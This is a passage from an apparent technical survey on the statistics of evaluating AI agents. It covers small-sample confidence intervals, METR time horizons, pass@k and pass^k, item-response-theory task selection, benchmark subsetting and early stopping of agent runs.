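*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes using the intraclass correlation to measure how consistent an agent is from run to run. A high value means that repeats add little, but the value also depends on which tasks are in the set. Adding both trivial and impossible tasks would raise it without making the agent more consistent on the rest.

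### Small samples

The confidence intervals so far use the normal approximation, which assumes that errors in a score follow a bell curve. It works well for thousands of tasks but badly for a few dozen. If an agent passes all 20 tasks in a benchmark, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, as though the agent could never fail.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals go wrong. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the smaller sets did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, which for n tasks and an observed rate p runs from the lower to the upper value of

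(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives almost the same answer.

Miller recommends the normal approximation, and the choice between it and the Wilson interval hardly matters for a single score near 50% on 100 tasks. The choice does matter for scores near 0% or 100% and for small subsets, such as the hardest ten tasks. The Wilson interval assumes one independent run per task, so repeated runs or clustered tasks need a method that accounts for them. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also produce unreliable intervals on small samples, and they favour Bayesian models in those cases.

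### Too few long tasks

METR's time horizons show that confidence intervals can be wide despite many runs per task if there are too few suitable tasks. METR typically runs each agent eight times on each of about 230 tasks, which fall into about 80 families of similar problems. To calculate a confidence interval, it repeatedly resamples families, then tasks within them, then runs, and refits the curve each time. The table shows how the intervals have widened as agents have improved.

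| Model | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 5.5 |

Opus 4.6 solved some of the longest tasks in the set, and its upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any of them. Running the agent another eight times on a 20-hour task would not show whether it can do a 60-hour one.

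With so few informative tasks, each one has a large influence. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours at the time, to eight or 20 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate fell from 12.0 hours to 7.2, mainly because of the research-engineering problems in RE-Bench. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results.

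Run noise is much smaller for such a model. When METR moved to new evaluation software, it retested five models on its old set of tasks. The horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 changed from 289 minutes to 270, although each confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to more than 20 hours. The other four estimates changed by 5% to 35%, some of which may be due to the software. To estimate an absolute horizon, METR would gain far more from adding 20 long tasks than from doubling its runs.

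### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k and pass^k, the measures of best performance and reliability, also depend on repeats. If p is the true success rate on a task, then

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

Nobody knows p exactly, and putting the observed rate into these formulas gives a biased answer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, who introduced pass^k, count combinations instead. If an agent passes c out of n runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

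pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six passes in eight runs, there are 28 possible pairs of runs and 15 in which both pass, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Squaring the observed rate of 75% would give 56%. The evaluator needs at least k runs of every task, and preferably more. With exactly eight runs, each task contributes only a yes or a no to pass^8.

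On an average attempt, an agent built on GPT-4o solved about 61% of the 115 customer-service tasks in the retail part of τ-bench, but its pass^8, the share of tasks solved in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If the agent had a 61% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass^8 would be only about 2% (0.61⁸). The actual score is much higher because some tasks are easy enough for the agent to solve nearly every time.

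The agent in the example behaves the same way. Its average success rate is 54.5%. If every task had that rate, its pass^8 would be 0.545⁸, or 0.8%, but it is actually 27%. Almost all of that comes from the 40 tasks with a 95% success rate, since 0.95⁸ is 66%. The 50% tasks contribute 15 points to the average but only 0.1 points to pass^8. The agent's pass@8 is 80%, because in eight attempts it nearly always solves the 50% tasks at least once, and it does so for a third of the hard ones.

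Pass^8 is the chance that the agent handles the same request correctly eight times. If eight customers instead bring different requests, drawn at random from the benchmark, the chance that all of them get the right result is the average success rate to the eighth power. For GPT-4o this is 2%, much lower than its pass^8, so a company that used pass^8 to estimate how often it would serve eight customers without an error would be far too optimistic.

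Part of the drop on τ-bench comes from the simulated customers, played by a language model that phrases its requests differently in each run. pass^8 therefore measures how the agent handles that variation as well as its own randomness. This is probably useful in a test of a customer-service agent, since real customers vary even more.

The gap between the two measures varies widely between agents. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 with the simpler scaffold solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts and 49.1% all five times. With the R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature zero, the same model averaged only 35.4%, and allowing five attempts raised its score by 24.9 points, the largest gain in the study. A single run with R2E-Gym would have badly underestimated the upper limit of the model's ability.

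Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy. They ran every model five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They define outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the observed success rate on each task. It is 1 if an agent always gets the same result on a given task and close to 0 if every task is a coin flip. When calculated from true success rates, it equals one minus four times the within-task variance, or 0.57 for the agent in the example.

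Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can attempt a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that a weak model that fails the same tasks every time counts as perfectly consistent on them. Consistency is therefore useful only alongside the average score.

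Running each task five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0 for consistency, but chance imbalances between passes and failures raise its expected score to 0.2 with five runs. With 20 runs, the expected score would be 0.05. The inflation is smaller for tasks the agent nearly always passes or fails, so it narrows the differences between models. A buyer who sets a consistency threshold also has to fix the number of runs, because the same agent would be expected to score lower with more runs.

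## When a smaller set of tasks is enough

Dropping half the tasks saves as many runs as halving the repeats, but it usually reduces precision more. Some tasks add almost no information, though, and evaluators can use earlier agents' results to identify them.

### What a results table reveals

Suppose four agents have each attempted the same five tasks once.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Score |
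|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 80% |
| Agent B | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 60% |
| Agent C | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | 40% |
| Agent D | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | 20% |

Every agent solves task 1 and none solves task 5, so neither task helps rank the agents. Dropping both would cut the number of runs by 40% without changing the ranking, but the scores would become 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%.

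Task 3 is the most useful because it separates four of the six possible pairs, by telling A and B apart from C and D, while tasks 2 and 4 separate three pairs each. If a share p of n agents solve a task, it separates n² × p(1 − p) pairs, so a task separates the most pairs when half the agents solve it.

Real results are messier, because weak agents sometimes solve tasks that strong ones fail. Item response theory allows for this. In the Rasch model described earlier, an agent's chance p of solving a task depends only on ability minus difficulty. Raising the ability by a small amount d raises that chance by about p(1 − p) × d, and the result of a single run has variance p(1 − p). Statisticians measure how much a run tells them about ability by squaring the slope and dividing by the variance:

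information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, which is the sum of the information from each task. With 25 tasks that the agent solves half the time, the total is 6.25 and the standard error is 0.4 units. With 25 tasks that it solves 90% of the time, the standard error is 0.67 units, and the evaluator would need about 69 such tasks to reduce it to 0.4.

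The p in this formula is the success rate of the agent under test, which is unknown until the agent is run. Earlier agents' success rate is a usable estimate as long as the new agent resembles them.

The Rasch model can be fitted even when the table of results is incomplete. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fits it to results in which many agents never attempted many of the tasks. Given one success and one failure picked at random from the table, the fitted model assigns the success a higher probability 93.7% of the time. This figure overstates how well the model would predict new results, because it was measured on the same results used for the fit. The fitted "difficulty" may also include other properties of the task, such as an overly strict or broken grader that makes the task look harder than it is.

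An evaluator can also choose each task based on the results so far. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Agent Psychometrics* on SWE-bench Verified, where they estimated that evaluating one agent costs $350 to $500 on average. They treated an agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part, both estimated from other agents, which gave them a first guess before running the agent. They then picked each task so that the agent's estimated chance of solving it was as close as possible to 50%. The first guess alone was as accurate as running about ten random tasks, but random selection had caught up by about 40 tasks. The method therefore saves most when the budget is tiny, and its first guess isn't available for a model or scaffold that nobody has tested.

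### Keeping the tasks of middling difficulty

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) proposes running a new agent only on tasks that earlier agents solved in 30% to 70% of attempts, a rule that needs no statistical software. The study tests the rule on published results for 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations across eight benchmarks, seven from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard plus Terminal-Bench 2.0. The leaderboard's own runs, including some added later, cost $46,000, which a survey wrongly attributed to a "reproduction" of the leaderboard by Ndzomga.

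If an agent's results help to choose the tasks, the subset will suit that agent unusually well. Ndzomga avoided this with nested validation, which means removing the test agent, choosing tasks from the remaining results, and then checking the subset against the removed agent's full results. A harder version removed every agent that used the same scaffold. Another used only agents submitted before the test agent, as a working leaderboard would have to. The table shows how closely the subset's ranking matched the full ranking in these two versions, where 1 means an identical order.

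| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | New scaffolds | Later agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | not tested | 0.95 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 28 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

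The rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. On the six benchmarks with cost data, it would save about $447 in total when evaluating a typical agent, including $189 on Online Mind2Web.

The study also reports Kendall's τ, which is easier to interpret. It is the number of pairs of agents in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs (with an adjustment for ties). A τ of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so 19 would be in the wrong order.

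Ndzomga gives 0.80 as the worst result across the tests, but that figure holds only if the evaluator uses whichever selection method turned out best on each benchmark. The average over all the methods was 0.73. At that level, about 26 of the 190 pairs would be in the wrong order. The middling-difficulty rule was the best method overall, so its figure is probably closer to 0.80.

Another reason for caution is that the subset is part of the full benchmark, and both scores use the same runs. Even if all agents were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, scores on a random half of the tasks would have a correlation of about 0.7 with scores on the full benchmark. The correlations in the table are well above that, but scores from a new run of the subset would match the old full ranking less closely than the table shows.

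Random subsets of the same size, averaged over the tests and 100 random draws, matched the rule on Terminal-Bench and came within 0.02 of it on GAIA, USACO and SWE-bench Verified Mini. The rule did better by 0.08 to 0.12 on τ-bench, CORE-Bench and Online Mind2Web, where success on one task is least predictive of success on another. Relying on a single random draw is also risky, since the worst one on Online Mind2Web had a correlation of only 0.54.

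The rule could not reduce SciCode, because only four of its 65 tasks fell in the 30% to 70% band. If each agent runs four tasks once, only five scores are possible, too few to rank 24 agents. Ndzomga suggests widening the band when it holds fewer than 10% of the tasks, first to 25–75% and then to 15–85%. At the edges of the widest band, p(1 − p) is about half its maximum.

### Why the order survives when the scores don't

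Ndzomga also used the subset to predict each agent's score on the full benchmark, but much less successfully. Predicted scores can be wrong even when the predicted order is right. Suppose three new agents score 30%, 50% and 70% on the subset, and we predict full-benchmark scores of 35%, 45% and 55% because earlier agents with the same subset scores got those results. If the new agents use a better scaffold that also helps on the hard tasks outside the subset, their true scores might be 45%, 55% and 65%, ten points higher than predicted in each case.

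The usual measure of such predictions is R², which is one minus the sum of the squared prediction errors divided by the sum of the squared distances of the true scores from their average. Here the squared errors add up to 3 × 10² = 300 and the squared distances to 10² + 0 + 10² = 200, so R² is 1 − 300/200, or −0.5. A negative value means guessing the average every time would have been more accurate.

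In the real results, too, new scaffolds reduced the accuracy of predicted scores more than that of predicted rankings. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² fell from 0.90 when Ndzomga removed one agent at a time to 0.65 for new scaffolds, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. On Online Mind2Web, R² became negative for new scaffolds, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. Ndzomga attributes this to new scaffolds mostly shifting or stretching all agents' scores, which doesn't change their order unless a scaffold suits one model much better than another.

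An evaluator who needs the score can draw tasks at random instead. If the agent's success rate on all T tasks is p, the standard error from running only k of them once is about

√(p(1 − p)/k × (1 − k/T))

For a random sample of 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and an agent that solves 73%, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points. The formula applies only to these 500 tasks and treats the outcome of each run as fixed. It needs no past results and holds for any new agent or scaffold, which isn't guaranteed with a hand-picked subset.

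*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating both the ranking of agents and their scores from 10% of the tasks in four versions of SWE-bench. A language model summarises old transcripts, and a more elaborate item response model uses the summaries to refine its estimates of each task. The method then chooses informative tasks from every level of difficulty. Its average score error was 4.1 points, and its τ of 0.89 means that about 6% of pairs of agents were in the wrong order.

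Most of this accuracy doesn't depend on the transcripts. The error rose to 5.4 points when the researchers selected tasks without them. It rose to 17.6 points when they kept the transcripts but took the most informative tasks regardless of difficulty, though τ fell only to 0.83.

Duan and colleagues compare their method with seven other methods built on item response theory, but not with a plain random sample. On the full SWE-bench, 10% is 229 tasks. By the formula above, a random sample of that size would have a typical error of at most 2.5 points, while their method's error was 4.8 points. They also held out agents at random, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with new scaffolds.

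### Choosing tasks without past results

A new benchmark has no past results to use in choosing tasks, and a company's private tests may never have any. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 ways of choosing tasks without past results, including random selection. It applies these methods to recorded results from ten agent benchmarks, each with 12 to 101 agents, and mainly reports what happens when an evaluator runs 20% of the tasks.

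Category partition, an old method from software testing, estimated scores best. It sorts tasks into groups by features visible beforehand, such as the project they come from, their length and whether they quote an error message, then takes one task from each group in turn. On SWE-bench Verified, its median error was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. For an agent built on GPT-5.2 Codex, it cut the cost from $225 to $47, with an error of 0.8 points.

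Category partition had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. An evaluator would not know beforehand whether it would work well on their benchmark. Asgari and colleagues find its overall advantage over random selection statistically significant, but they treat each of 298 combinations of agent and benchmark as a separate case. All the agents on a benchmark get the same subset, so one lucky subset counts as a success for every agent, and the evidence is closer to ten cases than to 298.

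The study also tests a version of Ndzomga's rule that selects the tasks with past success rates closest to 50%. This version estimated scores significantly less accurately than random selection did. Its median error on SWE-bench Verified was 12.6 points, because the typical agent fails a larger share of these tasks than of the whole set. The result is consistent with Ndzomga's advice against reporting raw scores from the subset.

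Finding failures requires different tasks. Asgari and colleagues asked a language model to rate each task on several aspects of difficulty, such as how hard the faulty code is to locate, and then ran the tasks with the highest difficulty ratings first. On SWE-bench Verified, 53 of the 100 tasks selected this way produced a failure, compared with 27 when tasks were selected at random. Rating the tasks in all ten benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 5 cost about $45, and the ratings can be reused for every later agent.

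But hard tasks cost more to run, which removes most of the saving. The 100 hard tasks cost $80 and the 100 random ones $45, so each failure costs about $1.51 with the difficulty ratings and $1.64 without them. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, each failure costs about $2.35 with the ratings and $1.95 with random selection. The ratings help a developer who wants to see many failures from few runs, but a sample chosen this way can't show which causes of failure are most common.

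### Why question-answering benchmarks shrink further

Researchers have reduced older question-answering benchmarks far more than agent benchmarks. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, a Stanford benchmark that tested each model on about 65,000 examples in 16 areas, and cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 with only small changes to the ranking. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, tinyBenchmarks used 100 questions to estimate scores on MMLU, a 14,000-question exam, to within about 2%. The same survey reports that the best reduction for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

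Much of this gap comes from the benchmarks' starting sizes. Cutting HELM to one hundredth of its size leaves 650 examples, more than all of SWE-bench Verified, while the same cut to a 50-task agent benchmark leaves less than one task. Precision depends mainly on how many tasks remain, and agent benchmarks start with few because each task is expensive to build and run.

Agents' results on a few tasks also predict their results on the rest less well. In Ndzomga's data, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks was only 0.03 to 0.30, depending on the benchmark. Single runs are noisy, and a new scaffold can change which tasks are hard for an agent.

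The percentage of tasks needed to rank agents reliably can differ widely, even between similar benchmarks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) looked for the smallest subset that consistently preserved the ranking of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The subset had 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld, but 52 of the 63 in OSWorld2.

The HELM study also used "ranking" more loosely. With few examples, the models fell into groups of similar quality, and even the full benchmark couldn't reliably separate models ranked next to each other. Perlitz and colleagues therefore suggest sorting the models roughly first, then testing only those near the top on more examples.

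Testing in two stages would work for agents too. Suppose 20 agents run a subset that costs 40% of the full benchmark, and only the best five run the remaining tasks. The total cost is 20 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6 = 11 full evaluations instead of 20, and those five agents are still compared on every task.

Perlitz and colleagues also found that dropping whole areas from HELM was much riskier than taking fewer examples from each one. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) keeps every area in the short version of its benchmark, which has five tasks from each, 40 in all. With 17% of the usual runs, the short version put 97% of pairs among 25 entries in the same order as the full benchmark (τ = 0.94). Almost any balanced subset of that size kept most of the order, and careful selection mainly made the scores more accurate.

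The same idea applies when an evaluator chooses tasks one at a time. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot and Kaisers, 2026) used game-playing agents and artificial data to compare ways of reaching a correct ranking quickly. When the rankings on individual tasks were very different from the overall ranking, covering the tasks in proportion led to a correct ranking faster.

### From "rankings suffice" to "run the subset"

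Ndzomga concludes that leaderboards should test new agents on the subset by default and reserve full runs for special cases, such as a large jump in capability. That follows if readers need only the agents' ranking, and if the subset reproduces it reliably and continues to do so as agents improve.

Ndzomga defends the focus on order by pointing out that absolute scores are already misleading, because benchmark tasks are a convenience sample and some graders are broken. This is a good argument for someone choosing between products. But a government that wants to know whether an agent can carry out a serious attack needs to see it attempt the hardest tasks, which the 30% to 70% band removes. There can be many such tasks. In *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on defensive security, a Rasch model fitted to the results predicts that even the strongest agent would solve 66 of the 250 tasks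 less than half the time. Those tasks add little to a ranking of current agents, but they would reveal a new ability.

The easiest tasks can matter even if they do little to rank the models. In the teammates benchmark, at least 95% of the entries passed 28 of the tasks, and 26 of those 28 test whether an agent resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* describes them as candidates for replacement because they hardly affect the order of the models. But a company deploying an agent might care more about a single failure on one of them than about the whole ranking.

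A random subset can also miss rare failures. If an agent has a dangerous fault that appears on only five of 500 tasks, a random sample of 100 tasks has about a one-in-three chance of including none of the five. A subset limited to tasks of medium difficulty might exclude all five, in which case repeating it would not reveal the fault.

Even readers who want only the order often care most about first place, where the subset is least reliable. The subset mostly misorders agents with nearly equal scores, and the top two are often that close. Even in HELM, which has far more data, Perlitz and colleagues found that a different but equally reasonable choice of areas would have swapped adjacent leading models 22% of the time. A subset is enough to reject a clearly inferior agent, but a buyer needs the full set and repeated runs when a contract depends on a two-point lead.

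The assumption most likely to fail is that the subset will keep working as agents improve. Suppose a new agent solves 95% of the tasks that earlier agents solved half the time. Each of these tasks now provides p(1 − p), or about 0.05, units of information about the agent's ability instead of 0.25. Under the Rasch model, the tasks the new agent solves half the time are those that earlier agents solved only 5% of the time, which the evaluator has dropped. The new agent could look only slightly better than its nearest rival because both solve nearly all the remaining tasks.

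Ndzomga's test on later agents is somewhat reassuring, but on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark with the clearest record over time, it covers only three and a half months. Evidence from question-answering benchmarks is less encouraging. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested 11 methods of predicting full benchmark scores on 19 benchmarks. All became much less accurate for models stronger than those used to fit them, and few then beat simply averaging the scores on a random sample of questions. The methods are therefore less reliable for the newest models, which evaluators most want to measure.

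A sudden rise in the pass rate on the subset is the simplest sign that the subset needs replacing. Ndzomga also suggests checking the rank correlation in occasional full runs and choosing new tasks if it drops below 0.75, but one new agent isn't enough to calculate a correlation. For a strong new agent, the formula for information is a reason to move the band towards tasks that the best recent agents solve half the time, instead of basing it on the average of all past agents.

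Several agents must run the full benchmark before the rule can save any money. Ndzomga estimates that it takes five to ten agents to make the rule usable and about 15 to make it stable. A team that plans to test three agents on a private benchmark would save nothing. The rule saves money mainly when somebody else has already published results for the full benchmark.

### Reusing runs that somebody has already paid for

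Ndzomga's study and the one by Asgari and colleagues didn't require running any agents, because the leaderboards they used publish each agent's result on every task. Many benchmarks publish only averages. Ndzomga asks their operators to release one plain file with a row for each agent-task pair, listing the outcome, model, scaffold and date. This would cost almost nothing, since the evaluator already has the data.

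*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a common format for evaluation results and a public collection of them. By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results that had come in 31 formats. Each record lists who ran the evaluation and the settings they used, and can include every task's result and the agent's tool calls. Programs automatically convert the output of popular evaluation software to the common format. Unknown settings stay blank rather than being filled in with assumed defaults.

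Those details matter because two results with the same label may not be comparable. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another because the reports used different software to run the test. A reader who compared two models using a score from each report could easily rank them in the wrong order. The collection keeps both scores and shows how they differ.

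Published scores can also help an evaluator decide which benchmarks to skip. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though 77% of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, and two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation where the data were complete. From a model's scores on five benchmarks, they could predict its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) makes similar predictions from recorded answers, even when the earlier models answered different questions.

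With a median error of 3.9 points, half the predictions are off by more than that. The completed table keeps 92.1% of model pairs in the right order, ignoring swaps between models within five points of each other. The predictions are accurate enough to decide whether a benchmark is worth running, but they can't replace a test for a particular danger, because they will be wrong about a model that departs from the usual pattern. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the benchmark can also show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the test data.

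### Mixing results from two platforms

METR had to combine old and new results in January 2026, when it moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. It ran five models on the old tasks under both systems and compared the success rates task by task.

Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under Vivaria. METR thinks Vivaria's instructions and tools happened to suit them slightly better. Average success across the five models was higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher under Inspect on 31. Only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference, no more than would be expected by chance. METR examined the tasks with the largest gaps and found no systematic cause.

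METR also ran three models under both systems on its new, larger set of tasks. Each model's time horizon differed by at most three minutes between the two systems. The time horizon of o3, which had looked worse under Inspect on the old tasks, was 119 minutes under Inspect and 116 under Vivaria. The choice of software therefore seems to have little effect on time horizons, although the effect could be larger for a model METR didn't test.

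Changing the tasks had a much larger effect. When METR switched to the new tasks and software together, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

These old and new results can go on the same chart for some questions, such as the long-term trend. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models and used its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was 196 days, both for the old results alone and for the mixture. That period contains about 11 doublings, so the trend hardly changes if the result for one early model is off by a factor of two.

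The same mixture would be misleading in a comparison of two recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, which is 2.3 times GPT-5's old figure but only 1.5 times GPT-5's new one. An evaluator who changes the tasks or the software can detect such a shift by rerunning a few old agents under the new conditions, preferably ones close in ability to the agents they want to compare.

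## Stopping runs and experiments early

Once an evaluator has chosen the tasks, the cost depends on the number and length of the runs. The evaluator can end a run when its result looks predictable, end a series of runs when the answer is clear, or cap the tokens each run may use. People call all three "early stopping", but they cause different errors.

### Predicting how a run will end

Agents often keep working after the result is settled. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-step run in which the agent made its only code change, which was correct, at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing it.

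EarlyEval is a program that watches a run and tries to predict its result:

1. It collects old transcripts of other agents on the same benchmark, with their final results. For SWE-bench Verified, it had 7,805 runs by 16 agents.
2. It cuts each transcript off after every step and labels each piece with the final result of the run.
3. It trains two predictors on these pieces, one to recognise success and one to recognise failure.
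4. When a new agent runs, both predictors give a probability after every step. If either probability reaches a preset threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted result. Otherwise the run continues to the end and the usual grader scores it.

The predictors take as input how often the agent has read files, edited code and run tests, when it first did each, and which errors came back. They also use a compressed version of the text and signs that the agent is stuck, such as repeated actions. If the benchmark publishes correct solutions, they also use how far the agent's work overlaps with them. Each prediction takes less than a millisecond, so it adds almost nothing to the cost.

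With a 95% threshold, EarlyEval stopped 35% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and saved 26% of steps, 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens. A full pass with GPT-5.5 cost $760 in June 2026, so the saving would be a little over $200 if cost falls in proportion to tokens.

The success predictor stopped 20.4% of runs and was wrong in 6.1% of those cases, which raised the average score by about 1.2 points. The failure predictor stopped 14.4% and was wrong in 3.3% of those cases, which lowered the average by about 0.5 points. The two errors partly cancel, leaving the average agent's score 0.8 points too high. Lowering the threshold to 75% cuts the number of steps by 63% but raises the typical error in an agent's score from 1.1 points to 4.1.

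Shi and colleagues always left the agent under test out of the training data. On Terminal-Bench, they also removed either every run with the same model or every run with the same scaffold. At a threshold of 90%, EarlyEval saved 25% of steps with an unfamiliar model but only 7% with an unfamiliar scaffold. The scaffold shapes when and how often an agent reads, edits and tests, so the predictors are seldom confident about a new one.

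The average error also understates the error for strong agents. For the Terminal-Bench ranking, Shi and colleagues used only the failure predictor, which can only lower scores when used alone, because the success predictor was unreliable there. With unfamiliar models, it lowered scores by 2.0 points on average, but it lowered the score of the OpenHands scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, one of the top three agents, by 4.6. The ranking still had a correlation of 0.959 with the ranking from full runs. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions of an agent during development, and full runs for published scores.

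### Agents that recover late

The failure predictor is wrong about runs that looked likely to fail but would have recovered and succeeded. Such recoveries are common in programming. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents recovered from their first mistake in 76% of software-engineering runs, but only 16% to 18% of runs that involved operating a computer.

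A new agent may also recover more often than the agents that produced the training data. Suppose 20 of 100 runs look stuck halfway through, and earlier agents recovered in one of every 20 such runs. Stopping these runs would lower an earlier agent's score by one point, but it would lower the score of a new agent that recovers in half of them by ten.

It is also unclear how much these predictors learn from the run itself. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. Suppose a predictor always predicts success on the first task and failure on the second, without using any information from the runs. Given one failed run and one successful run picked at random from all 20, it would still assign the failed run the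 higher risk 90% of the time, counting ties as half. But it could not distinguish a failed run from a successful run of the same task.

When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task by the same model, early predictions were right only 50% to 55% of the time, where 50% is chance. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found a similar result in 147,002 coding runs. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors did no better than chance. After 60,000 tokens, they reached 56% on the main set of runs, but by then 77% of those runs had finished.

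A predictor that mainly recognises hard tasks will stop a new agent on the tasks that earlier agents failed, where a new ability would show. The evaluator might as well leave those tasks out and save the first part of each run too. EarlyEval may do better, because it stops a run only when its prediction is confident enough, not at a fixed early point. Without information about the agent's behaviour, it saved 16% of steps instead of 26%, so behaviour matters. But Shi and colleagues report accuracy across all tasks together, which doesn't show how well EarlyEval separates good and bad runs of the same task.

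*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) sets the stopping threshold so that it ends no more than a chosen share of the runs that would have succeeded. With a limit of 5%, an agent that would solve 60% of tasks loses at most three percentage points. The limit has to cover the whole run, because each check adds to the risk of stopping a run that would have succeeded. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) points out that two checks that each let through 98% of such runs may together let through only 96%. The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the ones used to set the threshold.

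Another option is to stop the run and grade the work as it stands, with no prediction at all. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, tested this on about 6,000 runs of coding agents, stopping them once their own tests had passed. The points lost are

loss = r × u × d

where r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its code, and d the net share of those changes that turn a failure into a success. If the rule stops 70% of runs, 40% of those would have changed, and the net repair rate is 10%, the loss is 2.8 points. If only 10% would have changed, it is 0.7.

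In a repeat of the experiment on new runs, stopping after the tests had passed twice on the same code saved 23% of the cost and lowered the score by 1.0 point, though the data could not rule out a loss of more than two points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopping raised the score because the agent's later changes broke more solutions than they fixed. That gain is useful to a company that will use the same stopping rule in its product, but otherwise the evaluator gives the agent credit for solutions it would have gone on to break.

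Evaluators can test such rules on complete runs they already have. Because the stopped and full versions of a run share the same beginning, Yang and colleagues needed 56 tasks to detect a two-point change, compared with about 1,200 when they used separate runs.

### Ending a series of runs

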